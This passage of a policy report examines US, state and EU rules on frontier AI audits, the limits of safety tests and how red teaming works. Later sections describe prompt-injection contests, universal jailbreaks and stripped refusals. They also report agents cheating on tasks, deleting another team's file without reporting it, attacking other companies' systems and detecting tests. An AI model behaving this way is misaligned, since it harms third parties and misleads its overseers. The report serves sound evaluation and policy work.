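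The groups agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, and that a purely private system would be inadequate. The groups still disagree about whether auditing should wait for those standards, and whether any safeguard can make up for the client paying the auditor.

### What the law requires in December 2026

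No law in force in the United States requires a frontier developer to undergo an annual safety audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, starting in 2028. The table compares the main frontier laws with the most detailed federal bill.

| Law or bill | Who must comply | What it requires from the five measures | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published plan for assessing catastrophic risks and securing weights; no audit | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
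| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same companies | Similar plan; no audit | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Largely the same companies | Similar plan; annual third-party audit above $500 million in revenue | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Red teaming and security; outside evaluation through a voluntary code | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
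| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers, in tiers by revenue and spending | Published plan; annual audit; continuing outside assessment of the largest companies | Not enacted | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the three state laws share a template. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and require large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In Illinois, the framework must cover catastrophic risk assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the company's own use of its models, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. None of the three laws prescribes a particular kind of red teaming.

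Illinois added the audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A fact sheet from Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, describes how the audit will work. The developer retains a qualified auditor with no financial interest in the company. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted report and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

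The auditor will check whether the developer complied with its own framework. The law specifies the topics the framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the company, so a developer that promises little will pass more easily than one that sets itself demanding tests. The White House accord has the same weakness, though in Illinois the public will at least see a summary, and the attorney general can seek a fine.

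Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* groups Illinois with Virginia and California, but the Virginia and California laws it cites do not require any frontier developer to undergo an audit. Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state might license independent auditors, and could lead to a bill in early 2027. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the usual American term for such auditors. It also passed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. Lau and colleagues report that California's SB 1119, signed the same month, does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo outside audits of child safety.

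The EU AI Act is the only entry in the table that explicitly requires adversarial testing. It presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of such models must conduct and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

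The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the Code have an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter calls for independent outside evaluators as well as internal tests, with some exceptions. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, but the California and New York laws cover the first two only in part. The Code also partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which those state laws do not cover.

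The Act's closest equivalents to explainable AI and ethics review are in a separate part, on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role, and some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using a system. Providers may certify themselves for most of these uses. Under a revision the Commission proposed in November 2025, the high-risk rules start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The revision did not change the starting dates for general-purpose models.

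The US federal government still relies on requests to AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill on mandatory safety reviews. Senator Ted Cruz objected, which blocked its passage (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Because any one senator can block such a request, its failure is little evidence of how a majority would have voted.

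### Who would oversee the auditors

A company can obey a law that requires it to hire an auditor by choosing a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that supervises American accounting firms. This non-profit organisation would write standards for AI audits, subject to final approval by the government, and could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. The researchers hope this arrangement would give the body public authority while letting it change its standards as fast as the industry changes its models.

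The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would give the job directly to the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes three tiers. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a safety framework and an annual audit of their compliance with it. "Very large" developers, above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to retain a licensed IVO that could see unredacted records at any time.

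For the largest companies, the bill would remove much of the weakness in the Illinois audit. The IVO would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, regardless of what the company had promised. This would be more useful than checking whether a company followed its own plan, but also much harder, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

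An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The IVO, a private auditor, could not stop the model itself, but the Secretary could suspend or restrict it, including its use inside the company, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a final one. Developers could challenge the order at a hearing and in court.

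A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the rules this official would have to write, including those on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and the loss of a licence. It criticises the bill for establishing the office in a single line among the definitions. The Secretary of Commerce, whose department also houses CAISSI, would choose the Under Secretary, so the concerns about political pressure on CAISSI apply to the proposed office too. The bill's main safeguard, an annual report to Congress on the IVO market, covers the auditors' independence from industry.

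Supporters of private auditing have nonetheless welcomed the bill. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Others object that the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a provision aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Such a channel would help because employees often know what an auditor has failed to ask for.

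### Immature methods and scarce auditors

Opponents of a legal duty argue that nobody yet knows how to audit a frontier model well, and that a statute would lock in today's poor methods. A law that named particular tests in 2023 would have been obsolete long before 2026. CDT, a digital-rights organisation, sees real benefits in outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) supplies much of the evidence for the opponents' case. The paper says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

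Legislators have mostly avoided writing specific tests into law. Illinois requires a framework that the company updates every year, the EU moved the technical detail into a code of practice, and the FRONTIER Act would leave minimum requirements to an official who could revise them. Legislators can also give a law an end date. Two sections of the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of an audit also does not depend on how good the tests are. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it reported, who had access to the weights and whether managers overruled a warning.

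This reply is persuasive, but the less a statute specifies, the more it leaves to the companies that write the frameworks or the officials who write the rules. Supporters have to accept some rigidity if they want a standard that the developer does not control.

The shortage of auditors is the more immediate difficulty. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist. They counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first audits at even the lowest of their four levels of assurance. An auditor needs people who understand machine learning, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and many of those people work for the developers, which can pay them more.

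Supporters answer that requiring audits by law would create the profession of AI auditing. Few firms will train AI auditors until they can expect clients, and Illinois gives them about 18 months from the signing of its law to the start of the audit requirement. The revenue thresholds keep the number of developers needing audits small. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for the result, so one firm would not need every kind of expert. Brundage and colleagues also propose several grades of accreditation, which would let auditors start with simpler work.

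Demand can produce bad auditors as easily as good ones, though, if many companies need an audit signed by the same date. The EU's Code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. This spares companies from hiring unqualified people to meet a deadline, but it also gives a developer that doesn't want to be examined a reason to search half-heartedly.

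## The case that the measures prove too little or cost too much

Supporters of self-governance and supporters of mandatory verification disagree about who should apply the five measures, but both think the measures are worth applying. Sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Some think the tests reveal too little about real danger, some think developers test for the wrong harms, and some think the work costs more than it is worth, especially for small companies. Few people hold all three views, and the remedies conflict because a wider or more rigorous examination costs more.

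### Whether a test measures the danger

Nobody can directly observe how dangerous a model is, so testers measure something else and treat the score as a sign of danger. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

OpenAI's study of biological threats compared how well people found information with a language model and with the internet alone. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor praised the comparison with the internet, which earlier studies had lacked. But they pointed out that an attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment, and has to grow the organism without killing it or becoming infected. The study tested only a few hours of searching for information, not these harder steps. It therefore could not show whether a model would help with them, or whether finding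 information more easily would bring anyone much closer to a weapon.

Real-world outcomes sometimes provide the evidence that testing lacks. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Researchers could discover this because hospitals know which patients developed sepsis. Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check tests for that threat in the same way.

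The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) suggests that the problem goes beyond a few poor studies. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. It found that engineers in aerospace and medicine have theories for judging how far a test result applies, while evaluators of general-purpose AI models do not. Rewording a question can change the result, and a customer who trains the model further can undo its safety training. A developer can also train a model on the test questions or choose tests on which the model scores well.

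Two years later, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The results are even harder to interpret when a model detects that it is being tested.

Supporters of the measures can reply that an imperfect test still finds real faults. The Ada Lovelace Institute agrees that evaluations are useful, but considers them most viable for exploring risks, less viable for investigating a particular company, and least viable as a condition of releasing a model. This ranking weakens the case for a law that makes release depend on a test score. It matters much less for the parts of an audit that establish what a company did.

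### Why safety depends on use

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who test a model by itself are usually asking the wrong question, and that better tests would not fix this. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. In small tests of their own, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To refuse every request for a phishing email, a model would have to refuse requests for ordinary emails too.

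The same reasoning applies to other kinds of misuse. Most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Harm depends on the user's purpose and circumstances, which the user can hide. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a red team testing whether a model can be misused will always find that it can.

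They therefore recommend placing most defences where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners that block dangerous links. Developers should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Red teams should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and outsiders should lead them, because a developer has little reason to look for attacks it can't prevent.

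The argument has limits, and its authors state several. It mainly concerns misuse and applies less strongly to accidents. Some outputs, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, goes further and argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

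*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. "Upstream" work concerns properties that matter across many uses, such as a model's ability to evade human control. "Downstream" work assesses a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car along with its roads, speed limits and weather. Most of the tests in a system card are upstream, but many of the people a product could harm would be harmed by its use in a particular setting.

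AI agents have weakened the phishing argument since 2024. An agent that builds the fraudulent page, writes the email and sends it has much more evidence of the crime than a chatbot that writes only the email. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts. But in 2026 the developers' own agents broke into other companies' systems, and the problem was the agents' behaviour. That is a good reason to test the model as well as its surroundings.

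Kapoor and Narayanan still think model-level safety is only part of the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called for a broad set of defences against AI risks that includes alignment, but they want society's resilience to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think restrictions by a few careful developers will not be enough.

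Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, on which models have improved quickly. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they asked agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. High scores on checkable tasks may therefore exaggerate how close a model is to replacing researchers. This is a reason to use different tests, and the group plans to repeat its own as models improve.

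Supporters of self-governance can say that developers have already taken some of this advice. Anthropic relied partly on filters outside the model when it released Claude Opus 5.5, and a developer that keeps its weights private can also watch for suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can review hundreds of requests together. An auditor could check whether the monitoring works. But email scanners and hospital procedures belong to other organisations, so someone auditing the developer will learn little about them.

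### Harms that the tests leave out

A company could adopt every control in the White House accord without asking whether its model ranks job applicants fairly or whether lonely users come to depend on it.

Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), co-wrote research showing that Facebook's ad delivery system could produce biased outcomes and later led work on responsible AI at Meta, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), she and two colleagues warn that badly designed outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than people. CDT has also noted that most industry proposals for outside assessment focus on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil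 rights and liberties.

A 2021 New York City law made bias audits compulsory for automated hiring tools, but CDT thinks its scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The audits check for unequal effects by race, ethnicity and sex, but Alexandra Givens of CDT pointed out in a discussion published by the National Academies that they do not have to check for discrimination against disabled people. A tool could therefore pass the audit even if it rejects disabled applicants far more often than others.

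Effects on workers are even harder to fit into the five measures. A model that replaces a translator may be working exactly as its developer intended, so a red team would have no failure to report. The Ada Lovelace Institute favours broader evaluations that include effects on the labour market, energy use and whether people rely too much on a model's answers. It found that existing evaluations seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest, and that affected communities had little part in designing them. It suggests governments could require public participation.

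Developers have a reasonable case for focusing on catastrophic risks. They control the weights and can restrict dangerous abilities before anyone else has the model. Harms such as biased hiring can be easier for the employer to address, since it can see how a hiring tool treats its applicants and must already obey discrimination law. This division of labour works less well for a companion chatbot, because the developer may run the product itself and hold the only record of the conversations.

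Supporters of mandatory verification would add the missing harms to the law, as California did when it required audits of child safety for companion chatbots. Lawmakers would then have to choose how specific to make the standard. In a guide to auditing, CDT (2025) explains that checking against a defined standard can be very effective at triggering action, such as compulsory repairs or a ban on sale. But a precise standard requires deciding in advance which harms to measure, and an audit can miss the rest, as the New York law shows. Broader investigations, including interviews with the people affected, can find harms that the standard omits.

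### How an audit can mislead

Audit-washing is the use of a shallow or narrow audit to make a company or product look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. It doesn't require anyone to lie. Suppose a developer hires a firm to test only its model's filters against biological misuse, and the firm honestly reports that they work well. The developer then advertises an "independently audited" model, and a school buys it to mark essays, assuming someone has checked whether it marks fairly.

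Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers could mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She adds that an auditor's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the same firm helped design the controls. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules about who may do the work. But she is right that the White House accord does not specify who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two signatories could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

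An unpersuasive audit may also be worse than none if it reduces the pressure for a better one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and provide independent funding, because safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies select. Bogen goes further, telling an interviewer that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast.

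Supporters of audits can answer most of this by publishing what the auditor did and did not examine, as Desai recommends. The school in the example could then see that nobody had tested the marking. The public summaries in Illinois will give outsiders something to criticise. Under the accord alone, a vague claim in an advertisement will be much harder to challenge.

### The burden on small companies

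Critics who worry about innovation point out that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A small company needs a lawyer, records and an auditor just as a large one does, but has less revenue to pay for them. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that steep costs on model development would divert start-ups from building products, leaving a more concentrated market and fewer choices for consumers. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in such start-ups.

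The Cato Institute argues that audits and approvals slow experimentation even for products that pose no risk of the harm regulators have in mind, and that some start-ups will run out of money while they wait. People who would have benefited from products that never appear don't know what they missed, so this loss attracts less attention than an accident. Kapoor and colleagues, who don't object to regulation in general, make a similar point about resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

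Several cost estimates are in circulation, though none is the price of auditing a frontier model:

| Estimate | What it covers | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| About 17 per cent added to AI system expenses | Compliance in general, by industry estimates | Depends on which systems and duties count |
| Nearly $16,000 a year | California's privacy and cybersecurity rules, for a small business | Not an AI audit |
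| Profit margin falls from 13 per cent to minus 7 per cent | A start-up whose fixed compliance costs rise by 200 per cent | A calculated scenario |
| €31 billion | The EU AI Act's cost to innovators | An industry argument against the Act's current form |

The first three come from Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) and the last from The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026). Fixed costs like the California figure take a larger share of a small business's revenue. For a business with $500,000 in revenue, $16,000 is 3.2 per cent, but for one with $500 million it is about 0.003 per cent. The profit calculation may not be typical, because if nothing else changes, tripling a cost takes away 20 percentage points of margin only when the company already spends a tenth of its revenue on it.

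Cost estimates for Europe vary partly because they include different expenses. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) describes a dispute over quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. Ben Mueller's study for the Center for Data Innovation included these systems, at hundreds of thousands of euros each. European Commission staff left them out because most companies making AI systems already had one. Both sides could be right about different companies, since a medical-device manufacturer probably has such a system and a new software firm may not.

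An audit of a frontier model would probably cost far more than these everyday checks. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team. Such experts are scarce, so the first few audit firms will be able to charge a great deal.

Legislators have answered much of this objection by exempting small developers. Appenzeller and Perault themselves recommend thresholds based on revenue, because the cost of training is hard to define. Their example is a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built on one of Meta's open-weight models. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000, but the two companies' combined research behind it cost closer to $1 billion. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both use revenue thresholds, although the Act's annual audit could still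 apply to a well-funded start-up with few customers.

CDT also worries about what it calls "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from competitors. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, which Broadband Breakfast reports, may add to the suspicion. But the bill places its heaviest duties on the largest companies, so a wish to burden smaller rivals does not explain that support very well.

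Small companies are more exposed to rules on particular uses. Fortune describes a hiring tool that has to satisfy California's rules on testing and record-keeping, Colorado's on impact assessment and New York City's on independent audits, and each place defines its terms differently. In Europe, according to The Parliament Magazine, a company with 50 workers could find its industrial AI tool in the high-risk category. Some products in that category need a conformity assessment, a check before sale that they meet the legal requirements. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports delays in naming the bodies that carry out these assessments and a lack of agreed standards, so a company that wants to comply may not know how.

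That supports the reply in Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, which accepts that the EU's data-protection law has probably hurt innovation but considers unpredictable rules a bigger problem. If so, a single clear standard could cost less than several vague ones, even if it were stricter. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. This would be cheaper than an audit, but readers would again have to trust that what the developer published was accurate.

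AI may eventually make compliance cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that some laws could take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would also reduce the advantage of large firms. A start-up could then produce its records cheaply, but a qualified person might still have to check them, and AI auditing lacks qualified people more than anything else.

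## Does red teaming find the failures that matter?

In this section, a failure matters if it could cause serious harm outside the test. Developers and critics both accept that red teaming finds failures. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have got past the safeguards of every system they have attacked, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Developers value each finding as a fault they can repair before a criminal discovers it. Critics answer that testers find whatever is easiest to find, that companies often don't say what they repaired, and that a test with no failures proves much less than it appears to.

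### How a red-team exercise works

Red teaming starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and who would suffer. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's red team builds its threat model by starting with the harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it, because testers who start with a favourite attack are less likely to find a problem that affects anyone.

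A threat model can include users who mean no harm. Microsoft's testers, for example, have posed as a bereaved person talking to a chatbot and as an ordinary customer asking an image generator for a picture of a secretary and a boss.

Companies choose testers whose expertise suits the threat. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misinformation and bias (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). Companies use both their own staff, who can start early, and outsiders, who bring knowledge the staff lack.

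The choice of testers affects what red teaming finds. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowdworkers, who do short tasks online, to attack language models, and released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and that some kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to provoke. Such testers could miss any harm that takes days to provoke.

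The company also decides which version of the model the testers may use. Ahmad and colleagues compare four:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model without safeguards | What the model might do if every safeguard failed | How the finished product behaves; some abilities that appear only after further training |
| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether early protections, such as refusals, work | How safe the finished product is |
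| Unreleased model with its full set of safeguards | Whether training and filters work together | How well the company detects and bans abusive users |
| Released product | How all the protections work in practice | The chance to fix a fault before customers meet it |

In a manual attack, a person writes an input, reads the output and tries again, while an automated attack uses a program to do this thousands of times. Microsoft's red team built a free tool, PyRIT, that writes variations on an attack, sends them to the model and scores the answers. Repetition is useful because a model can respond differently to the same input. To look for gender bias in a model's pictures of secretaries and bosses, the team generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by people often worked as well as, or better than, attacks that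 need heavy computation.

Someone then has to decide which outputs count as failures. A second language model can do this for obvious cases such as sexual content, but Microsoft relies on specialists when the subject is medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. At OpenAI, testers record the input, the output, the type of harm and its severity, and staff compare the result with the company's policies. If no policy covers the result, staff have to write one or decide the behaviour is acceptable. The number of failures in a system card therefore depends partly on the company's rules. Ahmad and colleagues expect grading to become harder, because fewer people will know enough to judge the answers of more advanced models.

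At Microsoft, the staff responsible for a product fix the faults that red teamers find in it. In one case, the testers found that an outdated component in a video-processing service could have let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. The engineers updated the component and cut it off from the network. The fault was in ordinary software rather than the model, and security assessments also look for faults of this kind.

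After developers fix a fault, testers attack again because the fix may fail or create a new fault. Microsoft went through several rounds of this with its Phi-3 models. OpenAI turns successful attacks into tests that it can rerun easily. For DALL-E 3, it used the testers' prompts as examples, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and checked automatically whether the system refused or rewrote the forbidden requests. These tests can show that an old fault has come back, but they are much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

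### What contests and expert attacks have found

The largest public red-teaming contest of its time ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, held it with AISI, and its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 models break explicit rules in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Software judged the attempts, and human experts could review disputed decisions.

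The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4 per cent. A session could include several attempts, and 12.7 per cent of sessions succeeded. The session success rate was 27.1 per cent when attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read, and 5.7 per cent when they addressed the agent directly. The contestants got every model to commit every type of violation the organisers had specified.

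The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The attacks produced nearly every type of violation in most models within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on the others too, so products from several companies may share the same weakness. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

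These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work, because the contestants were trying to cause failures and the organisers picked attacks that had already succeeded. The tools were also simulated, so nobody lost money or medical privacy. The contest is much better evidence about persistent attackers, who need only one success and so can defeat even an agent that resists 96 attacks out of 100.

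Gray Swan still runs these contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents. In the contest of 16 to 27 November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant of 24 models and in 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. Even a 0.3 per cent success rate offers limited protection against repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 1,000 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A program can make 1,000 attempts quickly, although a developer that watches for abuse might close the account first.

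Some safeguards have nonetheless become much harder to defeat. AISI's experts tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart, looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. An expert needed only 10 minutes and an already public weakness to defeat the earlier system's safeguards, but more than seven hours and a new attack to defeat the later one's. AISI links such progress to extra layers of protection and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks.

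This is some of the best evidence that finding failures leads to better defences, but it comes from two different systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found it much easier to get past safeguards on other subjects, and some recent systems failed against basic, publicly available attacks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily remove its trained refusals. The seven-hour figure may also be out of date, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert's working time is therefore a less reliable guide to how much effort an attack takes.

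### Failures without an attacker

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. In reward hacking, or cheating, an agent satisfies the literal instructions for a task, or the program that scores it, without doing the job properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

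The tracker also covers attacks on the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The table shows three recent models for which Gray Swan has published all three results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Chance that one attack defeats chemical safeguards | Chance that one attack defeats biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
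| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The range across all the models is far wider, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs. Differences that large help customers choose an agent. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, so developers can't easily train their models to pass. But the company chose the 25 scenarios, and a model that rarely cheats in those may cheat more often in others. A harmless shortcut and the loss of another team's work also each count as one failure in the percentages.

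The tracker is strictly a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tests for comparing models fairly. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish benchmarks from red teaming, in which people look for harms that no benchmark covers yet. Both depend on somebody having thought of the harm, and the events of 2026 showed how much they can miss.

The agents that broke into other companies' systems that summer had instructions only to complete a cybersecurity test. In a separate incident at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most of its testing around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

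After these incidents, AISI built a test for the same behaviour and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, entirely in simulation and with the model's cyber filters turned off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The test therefore found a failure that matters, but AISI had designed it around behaviour that had already occurred and had first been discovered by accident.

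### What a clean result proves

If a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may not have turned up. A statistician can work out how high the rate might be.

If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, the chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of *p* that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

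(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
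| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

After 10,000 clean trials, a product with 100 million uses could still fail 30,000 times. It might also never fail, and testers can't tell which from the trials alone. That many failures would be tolerable if they were clumsy answers about cooking, but not if they came from an agent that deletes files, and testers would need many more trials to rule them out.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from the situations in which the product will be used. Running one scenario five times therefore provides less evidence than running five different scenarios. The limit is also of little use if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested.

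Attackers break the assumption of random sampling because they choose their inputs. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, it would probably not appear among 100 million ordinary requests. But an attacker who finds it can send it every day and post it online for others, and the safeguards will fail each time. Contestants in the 2025 competition saw at once whether an attack had worked and could refine the next one, so each attempt depended on the last, as it would for a real attacker.

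Red-team specialists who make 10,000 attempts to find faults are more likely to hit a rare one than 10,000 ordinary customers are, so a clean result from them is more reassuring. But because they don't choose their inputs at random, nobody can convert that result into a failure rate. A developer would be more accurate to report how many specialists attacked the product, how long they spent, what access they had and what they failed to achieve.

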